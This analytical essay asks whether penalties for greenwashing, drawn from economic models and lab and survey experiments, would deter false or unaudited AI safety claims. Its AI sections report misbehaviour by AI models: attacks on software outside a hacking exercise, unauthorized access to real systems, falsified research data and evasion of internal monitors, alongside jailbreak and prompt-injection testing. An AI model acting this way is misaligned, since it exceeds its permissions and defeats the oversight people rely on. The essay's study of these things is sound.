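# Greenwashing penalties and what they suggest about unaudited AI safety claims

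## Green claims, AI safety claims and what counts as a penalty

Companies often make claims about their products that buyers cannot check. For example, an electricity supplier may tell customers that their power comes from low-emission sources. The current at the socket is the same whatever generated it, so a household could pay extra for a green tariff for ten years without finding out whether the claim was true. Similarly, an AI developer may tell business customers that its newest model will not give useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A bank that uses the model to draft letters will not find out whether this is true by using it. Checking the claim properly would require specialists and probably access to the developer's own test results.

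If one of these claims is false, would anyone punish the company heavily enough that it would have done better to be honest? Researchers have studied this question for environmental claims for about two decades, looking at what buyers pay, how share prices move and what courts do. AI developers' safety claims are newer and often harder to check, and most have not had a full outside audit. The evidence on green claims is the nearest thing to a track record, but it is useful only as far as the two kinds of claim are alike.

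### Greenwashing and safety-washing

The word "greenwashing" goes back to 1986, when Jay Westerveld wrote an essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save water. According to Dini's *Fool Me if You Want*, Westerveld complained that the campaign drew attention away from the hotels' larger environmental effects. Reusing towels does save water, so from the start the word covered true but misleading claims as well as false ones.

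The European Union's financial supervisors have since agreed on a definition of greenwashing, published in the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024). It covers any statement or action about sustainability that does not "clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company or a financial product or service. The company need not have meant to mislead anyone, although intent or carelessness can make the case worse.

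The amount of greenwashing a study finds depends heavily on how broadly it defines the term. ESMA's *The financial impact of greenwashing controversies* (2023) collected 933 incidents of misleading communication by large European companies in 2020 and 2021. A search for the word "greenwashing" found 257 of them, while sorting by hand under the supervisors' definition found 630, mainly because that definition also covers misleading social claims, such as those about human rights. In the narrower sense, greenwashing is an environmental claim that does not fairly reflect what a company, product or fund does.

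The AI version of the term grew out of an older one, "ethics-washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces that word to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018, and complains that companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that the health data of 1.6 million people was shared with the company without a legal basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, writes that people in the technology debate had come to link the word "ethics" with "shallow appearances of ethical behavior".

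In 2022 and 2023, writers on two internet forums that discuss the dangers of advanced AI took up the term "safety-washing". *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for misleading people into believing that a company's products are safe or that the company prioritizes safety. Some of the methods in the post involve no false statements. A company can pick whichever school of safety research suits it, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power.

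A commenter under the post objected that the parallel with greenwashing fails because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter worried that the word could become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach. The post's author accepted the concern but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is all that clear either. The objection seems right about accusations over priorities and research agendas, but it applies much less to a statement like "we ran this test before release", which is true or false whichever approach to safety is correct.

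Safety-washing here means a claim by an AI developer that makes its systems or practices look safer than the evidence supports. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the term more narrowly, for safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general capability.

### Unverified, unsupported, false and broken

Accusations of either practice tend to confuse several different things. The developer's claim that its model gives no help with biological weapons is *unverified* if no independent party has checked it. It may well be true, since most true things that companies say about themselves are unverified. The claim is *unsupported* if the developer itself lacks good evidence for it, for example because it drew a sweeping conclusion from one short test, though the claim could still be true by luck. It is *false* if the model does give such help.

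A *broken promise* involves a statement about the future. An AI company may sincerely say in March, "We will not release a model before we have run these tests," and break that promise by October. An electricity supplier may likewise break a sincere pledge to close its coal plants by some date. A critic can tell that a promise was broken just by comparing it with what the company did, but would need to know what the company intended at the time to call it a lie.

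Accurate statements can mislead too. *Greenwashing and Information Asymmetry* (Simões, Correia and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes false statements from vague wording ("eco-friendly", with no criteria) and from selective disclosure, where a company advertises one good property and leaves out a large bad one. We can sensibly fit selective disclosure into the scheme by judging the message an ordinary reader takes away. If a developer reports the three tests its model passed and leaves out the two it failed, each sentence may be accurate, but the message that the model passed its tests is false.

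These distinctions matter because most studies of penalties start from *exposure*, the moment when outsiders credibly report that a claim is false, unsupported or broken. ESMA's study of controversies, for example, uses public allegations, which ESMA warns show how people perceive a company, not how often greenwashing occurs. Event studies also require news, because they compare a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without it. Such samples therefore exclude companies whose false claims nobody ever questioned, as well as companies whose claims were true but unaudited.

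The fall in a company's share price after it is exposed for greenwashing is an estimate of what getting caught costs. It is very weak evidence of whether investors or customers penalize a company for having no audit. Anyone who treats it as a penalty for unverified claims will overestimate how much investors and customers discourage those claims.

### What buyers find out, and when

Economists sort the properties of goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson began the scheme in 1970. Buyers can inspect a *search* property, such as the cut of a coat, before paying. They can judge an *experience* property, such as the taste of a wine, only by using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence* property, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

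Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists have used the term "credence good" for two different situations. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs. For example, a mechanic both diagnoses the fault in a rattling car and sells the repair, and the motorist can tell afterwards that the car runs but not whether it needed all the new parts. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it. The standard examples are dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity.

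Customers cannot check most green claims for themselves. They also cannot see whether an AI model's safeguards work, and they usually rely on the developer to tell them how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards, much as car owners rely on a mechanic to tell them which repairs they need.

Dishonest sellers are usually thought to be punished through their reputation, because a firm that cheats loses its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, a firm can sell good products at the price of good products, or secretly sell bad ones at the same price. If it cheats, every buyer hears of it by the next period and none ever pays that price to the firm again. Even with a penalty this severe, the firm stays honest only if honesty earns it a continuing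 profit above its costs, because without that profit it has nothing to lose by cheating.

Let *h* be the honest firm's extra profit per year, *c* the cheat's, and *r* the interest rate. Receiving *h* every year forever is worth *h*/*r* today, while receiving *c* for one year and then nothing is worth *c*/(1 + *r*). Honesty is more profitable as long as *c*/*h* is smaller than (1 + *r*)/*r*. At an interest rate of 5% that threshold is 21, so cheating is more profitable only if its single good year brings in more than 21 times an honest year's extra profit.

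This reassuring result depends on buyers finding out the truth, and Klein and Leffler explicitly treat quality as an experience property. Suppose buyers have only some chance *q* of learning the truth each year, and the cheat collects *c* until they do. Cheating is then worth *c*/(*r* + *q*), and the threshold drops to (*r* + *q*)/*r*. The threshold is 2 when *q* is 5% a year and 1.2 when *q* is 1%, so at 1% a false claim that raised profits by a quarter would be worth making. If buyers never learn, any gain makes cheating worthwhile, and reputation does not deter it.

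Laboratory evidence points in the same direction. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people act as sellers and customers in a market resembling car repair, and varied the rules. Making sellers liable for delivering sufficient quality had a crucial effect on how well the market worked, while letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. However, earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues cite, found that reputation does help when customers can see the quality after purchase.

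The 2011 experiment allowed only a limited form of reputation, which is a reason for caution about its result. Customers could remember their own dealings with a seller but could not learn how others had fared, and there was no equivalent of a newspaper or campaign group to tell them. However, they could at least see whether their problem had been solved, whereas a household on a green tariff cannot see whether it got what it paid for.

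### When a false claim pays

All this reduces to a rough test. A false claim pays when

G > p × L

where *G* is the company's gain from making the claim, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss that follows exposure. The break-even chance of exposure is *G* divided by *L*. The gain has to be measured against the company's best honest course, which may be to keep quiet or may be to spend the money that would make the claim true.

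A penalty, as counted in *L*, is any loss a company suffers because of a claim it made: lost sales, a lower share price, fines, damages or a higher cost of capital. Dini divides sanctions into direct ones, such as a fine or the withdrawal of a certificate, and indirect ones, such as damage to reputation. A fall in the share price already reflects the lost sales and fines that investors expect, so adding all three would count the same losses twice. Exposed greenwashing can also make buyers distrust green products in general, as Simões and colleagues argue, but the sales that honest competitors lose as a result don't count towards the greenwashing company's *L*.

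A customer who pays less for a claim because nobody has audited it also imposes a penalty, even without any exposure. That penalty belongs in the test as a smaller *G*.

Dini's own experiment closely models the test. Sellers receive either a green or a conventional version of a household product and choose whether to label it green. An authority checks labels at random, and if it finds a false one, it fines the seller €0.60 and cuts the price to the conventional level. Green versions sold for €0.73 more on average across the products, so a seller who is caught loses €1.33, the premium plus the fine. If the product sells at either price, and ignoring a small labelling cost, lying is profitable on average until the chance of a check reaches about 55%.

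With the same fine, the break-even chance is about 37% for soap, which has a green premium of €0.35, and about 73% for coffee, which has a premium of €1.60. Dini found that enforcement worked mainly by deterring sellers, as the test would predict.

The test assumes that a company knows its claim is false. Many companies do not know, and the supervisors' definition of greenwashing allows for that. An AI developer in particular may be unsure what its own model can do. For such a company, *p* × *L* is a reason to check a claim before making it, but a weak reason if *p* is small.

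Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer knows its model will help people make biological weapons and considers claiming that it won't. The claim would bring in $25 million of extra profit from cautious customers. Fixing the model would cost $40 million, more than the claim would earn, so the best honest option is to say nothing, and *G* is $25 million. Exposure would cost $70 million in lost sales and $30 million in fines and damages, so *L* is $100 million and the lie breaks even at a 25% chance of exposure. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $10 million and the lie has an expected net gain of $15 million. To deter the lie at that chance of exposure, *L* would have to exceed $250 million.

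If customers grow wary and pay less for unaudited claims, so that the claim brings in only $15 million, the break-even chance falls to 15%, but lying is still profitable. A rival that makes the same claim truthfully, also without an audit, loses the same $10 million of profit as the liar.

A cheaper fix changes the result more. If making the model safe cost $8 million and customers still paid $25 million, the developer would make $17 million by fixing the model and $15 million on average by lying, so it would choose the fix even with the same chance of exposure and the same penalty.

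## Sorting claims by who can check them

The 10% chance of exposure in that example was invented. A realistic figure for an actual claim depends partly on who could find the claim false, what the check would cost them and how soon they could finish it. Lying is risky if any customer can test the claim for $100 in the week of release, but much safer if only the company's own security staff can test it, unless one of them tells outsiders.

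### Green claims

Recycled content is hard to check even though a laboratory can buy the bottle, because recycled plastic looks like new plastic and has nearly the same chemical makeup. According to the University at Buffalo's *New device and method detect percentage of recycled plastic in plastic products* (2026), there is still no quick and reliable way to measure how much of it a product contains. Researchers at the university are trying to develop one. They measured how samples of PET, a common plastic in bottles and jars, hold a static charge, store electrical energy and respond to infrared light, and then trained a machine-learning model on the results. The model was more than 97% effective at determining the recycled share in samples with up to 50% recycled material.

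Other methods leave more room for exaggeration. *Thermal and Chemical Characterisation of Reprocessed PET* gives error margins of ±10% for infrared measurements and ±15% for Raman spectroscopy. With these margins, a laboratory could catch a bottle sold as fully recycled that is only half recycled, but probably not one labelled 50% recycled that contains 45%. Two common certificates, the Recycled Claim Standard and the Global Recycled Standard, confirm only that recycled material is present, according to the same paper. The recycled share of cotton is no easier to measure. *An analytical toolbox to verify the presence, quantity and origin of recycled cotton fibres in textile garments* describes how damaged fibre ends under a microscope reveal recycled cotton, while fibre lengths give only an approximate share.

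The bottle carries no trace of its factory's emissions. Checking them requires fuel bills, meter readings and access to the factory. An auditor who has these can probably check the company's figure within weeks, but a shopper or rival without them can do little more than compare it with figures from similar factories.

Even full access may not be enough to verify a carbon-neutral claim. Shell offered British and Dutch drivers the chance to pay an extra cent per litre towards forestry projects, and marketed the fuel as carbon neutral. The projects make up for the fuel's emissions only if the forests would otherwise have held less carbon. An auditor can count trees and confirm payments, but can only estimate what would have happened without the projects, a weakness behind many carbon-credit failures. An advertising regulator doesn't have to settle that question, because it can ask for the company's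 evidence and rule against a claim that goes beyond it. The carbon-credit firm Abatable reports that the Dutch Advertising Code Commission ruled Shell's campaign misleading, and also its later wording, "CO2 compensation".

### Errors, children and misuse

AI safety claims span a similar range, and four groups might check them. A user sees only their own conversations. A large customer, such as a bank, can also search its own records and test a model before buying. An outside tester, such as a university group or a government institute, can put thousands of prepared questions to the model, usually through the same paid interface as everyone else. An auditor with inside access would also see the developer's internal records and the model without its safeguards.

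Claims about error rates are the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with its new model, says that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this on private conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, but they can cheaply run one with their own questions. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal benchmark for hallucinations (cases where a model makes things up). If the real gap is that large, about 180 questions per model would usually reveal it.

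Asking a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of 2,000 tokens, would cost $105 at OpenAI's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is roughly three quarters of a word.) Marking the answers would cost more, since it would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. A university group could still finish within a few weeks. A large customer could run the same test on its own documents and learn more about its own risk than it can from OpenAI's figure. A single user will notice some mistakes but cannot work out an error rate from them.

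A different result from the outsiders would not prove OpenAI's claim false, because they used different questions. An auditor could rerun the original test and look for mistakes, including honest ones, in how OpenAI ran it. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the tests. The score on the version for clinicians rose from 63.4 on the launch page to 64.7 on the corrected card, so the mistake seems to have made the model look slightly worse.

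OpenAI also says that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. A parent may come across one bad conversation, while an outside tester can open an account as a 14-year-old and try hundreds, on subjects such as dieting or self-harm. But OpenAI scored the model with its protections for minors in place, and these apply to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. The score therefore leaves out children the system mistakes for adults. Only someone with inside access could estimate how many there are, for example by comparing the system's predictions with verified ages.

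Claims about misuse cover both what the model could do for a criminal and how well the safeguards prevent it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Outsiders can hardly test that judgement, because the safeguards block the relevant questions and only weapons specialists can assess the answers. An auditor would need those specialists and a copy of the model without safeguards.

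Outsiders can test the safeguards themselves. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse. A single working jailbreak would disprove a claim that the model never helps with weapons, but developers rarely claim that much. OpenAI says that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, and a tester can only refute that by trying many attacks on both models. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the full product's extra filters, which outsiders normally face, so their results may differ.

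A related test by the company Gray Swan, working with OpenAI, shows what a proper comparison involves. It used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A bank that uses the model to draft letters has little reason to run such a test, and an ordinary user who tried might lose their account.

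### Safety frameworks and stolen models

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders can judge the wording of these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A high grade means that a company has promised the right things, but it doesn't show whether the company does them.

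OpenAI says that its framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, and that it paused noncompliant work until the work complied. Anyone can check whether a promised document came out on time, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI paused anything. A large customer could ask, and would probably get a written assurance. An auditor with dated internal records could compare what the policy required with what people did, a fairly ordinary job that would take perhaps a few weeks.

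Reviewers with access can also find a claim unsupported. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One of its complaints was that a survey on the use of the model provides little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

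It is even harder to check how well a developer protects its models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI says it protects Astra's weights with encryption and stricter access controls. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains five levels of security defined by the research organisation RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. The speaker says the leading developers' actual levels are not public and estimates that most are between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3. Another informed estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at about level 3.

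Outside testers cannot do much better, since breaking into a company without permission is a crime. An auditor could inspect the controls and hire people to attempt a break-in, but a failed attempt shows only that this team failed in the time it had. Companies also have good reason to publish little, because details help thieves. Anthropic gave weight security about two pages in its February report. A false claim about weight security could go undetected for years. Even a successful theft may never be discovered, since the company still has its own copy.

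### Hidden goals

Some claims concern what a model is trying to do. In a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 showed a "Lack of Consistent Dangerous Goals", and discussed whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the claim that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". OpenAI's launch page goes further and calls Astra the world's most aligned model. ("Aligned" roughly means that a model does what people intend.)

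A user cannot check any of this, and a large customer might at best find a strange incident in its own logs. Outside testers can set up situations that could lead a model to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute has a model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and watches whether it sabotages safety research.

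The institute ran those tests on Astra and found no sabotage. It also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, and the model sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. OpenAI had run a somewhat similar test, with a forbidden but easier target next to a very hard task, and Astra never attacked the forbidden target. To its credit, OpenAI published both results in the system card and warned that its own result did not show how Astra would behave elsewhere.

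Inside access would help an auditor, but even developers can overlook things in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and these included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months and found it in August because it was collecting files for METR, an outside organization, to read.

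### What a benchmark score leaves open

Developers support many of these claims with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. If the questions are public, anyone can check the score. But a correct score does not guarantee that the safety claim based on it is true.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most. That mix captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the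 reverse of the other. The researchers counted anything under 40% as low.

Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had an 82% correlation with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions, had an 81% correlation. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore expect to raise either "safety" score just by training a more capable model. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Two formulas for scoring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 95.5% and 20% on the same language benchmark.

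A safety claim can be true even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause, and a hospital would be right to prefer it. The correlation mainly undermines the suggestion that the developer did special safety work. The percentages are also out of date, since they describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, but anyone with current scores could repeat the method.

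*Safety Washing* (2026) addresses a different problem, that models which score well on safety benchmarks may behave worse in real use. The paper defines its title as the "systematic overestimation of LLM safety by current evaluation infrastructure" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). It distinguishes the ordinary mismatch between test questions and real use from a structural break between the two, describes five ways the overestimation arises, and offers auditors a scoring scheme called the Safety Washing Index. Under this definition, an honest developer can run a standard test correctly and still publish a misleading score. Rerunning the test would then confirm the score without correcting the mistake.

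### Whether tests can show that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims cannot be verified by any test of behaviour, however careful. They accept such tests for showing that a model has some ability, or that its error rate on a specified task stays within a limit. They object to using them to show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. A model with no hidden goal and a model that conceals one whenever it is tested would produce the same test record, so we cannot tell from the record which of them we have.

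Even when nothing is concealed, a model with a clean test record may still fail in use. If a tester sees no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times. The 0.3% limit applies only to tasks like those tested.

The argument about concealment is valid, but it requires the second model to conceal its goal perfectly, and at least some current models fall far short of that. When the safety lab Apollo Research gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data, Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If a test catches some of the models that have hidden goals, passing it is evidence that a model doesn't have one. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the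 test would catch half of such models and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would catch nine in ten, a pass lowers it to about 1%. The chance stays at 10% only if the test would catch none, which is the case Seth and Sankarapu describe.

Nobody knows how often testers catch hidden goals in models. Researchers can estimate this rate by deliberately training hidden goals into models and seeing whether other teams find them, but goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. Models may also behave differently when tested, which is partly why Apollo thought Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

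Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that read its internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. This would be an improvement, but a probe's accuracy is known only for the kinds of deception that researchers have already identified, so the original problem would remain in a milder form. They concede that their proposal might replace one weak form of assurance with another, and call this the strongest objection to it. They also say that independent checkers currently lack the access these methods need.

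I think a better reply is for developers to claim that their monitoring would catch a model with harmful goals, rather than that the model has none. Testers can check this without knowing the model's goals, by telling it to misbehave and seeing whether the monitors detect it. OpenAI did this with Astra and found that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors, so claims of this kind can fail a test. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often concern the model itself and not the safeguards around it. That is partly their own inference, because they worked out what 21 laws and policies implicitly assume and checked only four against the original legal text.

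Developers can also limit themselves to claims about their evidence. "We ran these 500 tests and found no sabotage" is less reassuring than "our model has no hidden goals", but an auditor can check it against the test records. The table compares the claims by how they can be checked. The times are rough judgements and assume that someone tries to check.

| Claim | Ordinary buyer or user | Large customer | Outside tester | Auditor with inside access | Soonest useful check |
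|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled content | Nothing | Can send samples to a laboratory | Can estimate the share, within a margin of error | Can also trace purchases of material | Days to weeks |
| Factory emissions | Nothing | Can demand records before buying | Can compare with similar factories | Can check fuel bills and meters | Weeks |
| Carbon neutrality through offsets | Nothing | Can ask about the project | Can challenge the assumptions | Can confirm trees and payments, but not what would have happened otherwise | Months, and never complete |
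| AI error rate | Sees single errors | Can measure the rate on its own work | Can measure the rate on new questions | Can rerun the developer's test | Days to weeks |
| Limits for under-18s | Sees single bad conversations | Little, unless it serves children | Can pose as a child many times | Can estimate how many children the system takes for adults | Days to weeks |
| Resistance to misuse | Almost nothing | Little | Can find jailbreaks and compare models | Can test the model without safeguards, with specialists | Days for a jailbreak, months for the model's abilities |
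| Following a safety framework | Can see whether documents appeared | Can ask for assurances | Can grade the wording and compare it with public actions | Can compare internal records with the promises | Weeks, once access is agreed |
| Security of weights | Nothing | Can ask for assurances | Can make an informed guess | Can find weaknesses, but cannot show there are none | Months |
| No hidden or harmful goals | Nothing | May notice a rare incident | Can catch bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out | Can gather stronger evidence, but no proof | Days to catch an obvious case, otherwise unknown |

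## Measuring what an unverified claim earns

Buyers who cannot check a claim can protect themselves by paying less for it. If most did, *G*, the company's gain from making the claim, would be small even if the claim were false and nobody exposed it.

Measuring what an unverified claim earns takes two comparisons, one with no claim and one with a verified claim. Suppose a box of tea sells for £3.00 with no environmental claim, £3.50 with an unchecked claim and £3.60 with a certified one. The unchecked claim earns the seller 50p, and a certificate would add another 10p. A researcher who compares only certified tea with plain tea will find a 60p premium but can't tell how much of it the certificate earned. Most of the available studies have a similar gap.

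### A market with real donations

Etilé and Teyssier (2012), in *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, built a market in a Paris laboratory. They ran 22 sessions, each with 8 sellers and 12 buyers who traded an imaginary good for 20 rounds, using tokens worth 12.5 cents each.

In each round, a seller first decided how much to spend on each unit. The minimum was 20 tokens, and anything above that went to a charity such as the Red Cross. The experimenters really paid these donations. The seller then set a price, which could not be lower than the unit's cost. Buyers saw all the prices, had to buy at least four units each, and kept whatever they did not spend. They never learned how much of a unit's cost had gone to charity, which made the donation a credence property.

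The market came in four versions:

- **No labels.** Sellers could post only a price.
- **Certified labels.** Sellers could add a label only if the unit gave at least 5 tokens to charity. The computer enforced this perfectly.
- **Unchecked labels.** Any seller could add the label. If the donation was below 5 tokens, there was a one-in-three chance that a warning would appear next to the offer before buyers chose. The warning stood in for journalists and campaign groups.
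- **Unchecked labels with names.** The rules were the same, but each seller kept one letter from A to H throughout, so buyers could remember who had cheated.

The table gives averages for rounds 6 to 20, after prices had settled. Trading profit is the total for all eight sellers in a round, excluding the fixed 50 tokens each seller also received.

| Market | Share of sales with a label | Price with label | Price without label | Donation per labelled unit | Donation per unit, all sales | Trading profit |
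|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | None | 22.50 | None | 0.39 | 102 |
| Certified labels | 28% | 27.39 | 21.31 | 5.18 | 1.50 | 78 |
| Unchecked labels | 93% | 23.53 | 22.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 144 |
| Unchecked labels with names | 65% | 23.16 | 20.24 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 84 |

With certification, most certified units sold for 26 tokens and most uncertified units for 21, and donations per unit nearly quadrupled. Before the market opened, each participant had divided 50 tokens between themselves and a charity. Buyers who had given more to the charity bought far more of the certified units, so the label helped them find what they wanted.

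When nobody checked the labels, almost every seller used one, so buyers could learn nothing from them. Buyers could have worked this out from the prices. Sellers could not charge less than a unit cost them, so anyone selling a labelled unit below 25 tokens must have given less than 5 to charity, and about two thirds of labelled units sold for 21 or 22. Buyers still paid about one token more per unit than in the market without labels. Sellers passed on about a fifth of that to charity and kept the rest, and their trading profit was 41% higher. (The paper reports 8% because it includes the fixed payments in profit.) Etilé and Teyssier call this a halo effect, in which the label made a good impression that buyers did not check against the price.

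Buyers paid about 1 token extra for the unchecked label and almost 5 for the certified one, a discount of roughly four fifths. A discount for unverified claims deters lying only if it is larger than what the seller saves by lying. Here it was smaller, because an honest label cost the seller at least 5 tokens per unit and a dishonest one cost nothing, so lying remained profitable. After costs and donations, sellers earned about 2.9 tokens on a unit with an unchecked label and 2.2 on a certified one.

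The size of these effects is uncertain because each version of the market ran only five or six times. The higher price in the market with unchecked labels could be due to chance, and the rise in profit from labelled offers is significant only at the lenient 10% level. There is much clearer evidence that unchecked labels did not raise donations the way certification did.

Identifying sellers by name removed the extra profit but did not make sellers more generous overall. Labelled units gave more than unlabelled ones, mainly because sellers without a label gave almost nothing. A warning cut an offer's share of sales by more than a third in the same round, but a warning in the previous round had no detectable effect. This fits what Dulleck and colleagues found, that letting customers recognise sellers had little effect.

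The experiment differs from the market for AI. A one-in-three chance of a warning in every round is probably high for a safety claim that outsiders can hardly test. The certificate was free and always right, while real auditors charge fees and make mistakes. But the experiment is closer to AI than most consumer studies are in who benefits. The donation went to a charity rather than the buyer, and safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect people other than a bank that pays for the model.

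### Tea drinkers and purchasing managers

Surveys can reach more typical buyers, though usually without real purchases. In *Transparency of carbon-neutral labels*, Ozdemir-Oluk (2026) asked 1,339 British tea drinkers to choose between hypothetical boxes of 80 teabags. Each person made eight choices between two boxes, with the option of buying neither. The boxes cost between 90p and £6.90, and could carry a carbon-neutral label, an organic label, an ethical trade label or some combination. These choices show how much buyers value each label. If they are equally happy with a plain box and a labelled one that costs 50p more, they value the label at 50p.

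All participants read a neutral explanation that a company can become carbon neutral by cutting its own emissions, paying for projects such as tree planting elsewhere, or both. A third then saw a label with only the words "CO2 neutral". Another third saw a label stating that the company had achieved 95% of its neutrality through outside projects and 5% through its own cuts, and the rest saw a label with a 50–50 split.

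The plain label was worth 55p, about 14% of the average price. The 95–5 label was worth 52p and the 50–50 label 32p, but these differences were not statistically significant. The company earned no detectable premium from disclosure or from making half of the cuts itself. The result was the same among people who could correctly say what offsetting means.

The 55p is a useful estimate of what an unverified claim earns, because Ozdemir-Oluk invented the labels and nobody could have recognised a trusted certifier behind them. However, a label with percentages gives more detail about what the company says it did without verifying it, and buyers might ignore that detail but still pay for proof.

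They might also look more closely at the claims if they could compare them. Ozdemir-Oluk cites an earlier German experiment on coffee, by Bek, in which people would pay 66% more for real emissions cuts than for offsets. Those participants saw both kinds of label, while each tea drinker saw only one kind of carbon label. A customer who reads one AI developer's system card is like the tea drinkers, while a procurement team comparing system cards from three developers is more like the coffee buyers and may notice that only one let outsiders run the tests.

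A certificate's effect may also depend on how much buyers trust the source. In an online survey of 1,278 UK consumers, people who trusted government and environmental groups were more likely to say they would use those bodies' labels, whether or not an outside auditor certified them. People who distrusted business were 19% more inclined to buy goods with the Soil Association's organic label, which the researchers classed as a business association's label with outside certification. They were no more inclined to buy goods with the Mobius loop, a recycling symbol the researchers classed as a business label without outside certification.

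This is weak evidence about certification, since an organic food label and a recycling symbol differ in many other ways. If the pattern is real, the AI developers with the best reputation for safety would gain least from an audit, because their customers already believe them.

*An experimental study on the susceptibility of purchasing managers to greenwashing* (Khan and Hinterhuber, 2025) covers the buyers most like an AI developer's business customers. Khan and Hinterhuber asked 465 purchasing managers in the European Union how much more than the usual price they would pay for a laptop, a pair of safety gloves and some copy paper. One group saw products with vague or exaggerated claims, such as "100% carbon neutral", and no proof. The other saw similar products with certificates.

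The managers offered 17.0% extra for the laptop with unsupported claims and 15.6% for the certified one. For the gloves the figures were 15.1% and 15.5%, and for the paper 15.0% and 12.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was for the paper, where the managers offered more for the unsupported claim.

The managers could probably tell the products apart. Before the experiment, Khan and Hinterhuber asked 211 other purchasing managers to judge whether the products looked sustainable or greenwashed, and most got it right. It seems that managers notice the difference when asked about it but don't think of it when asked about the price.

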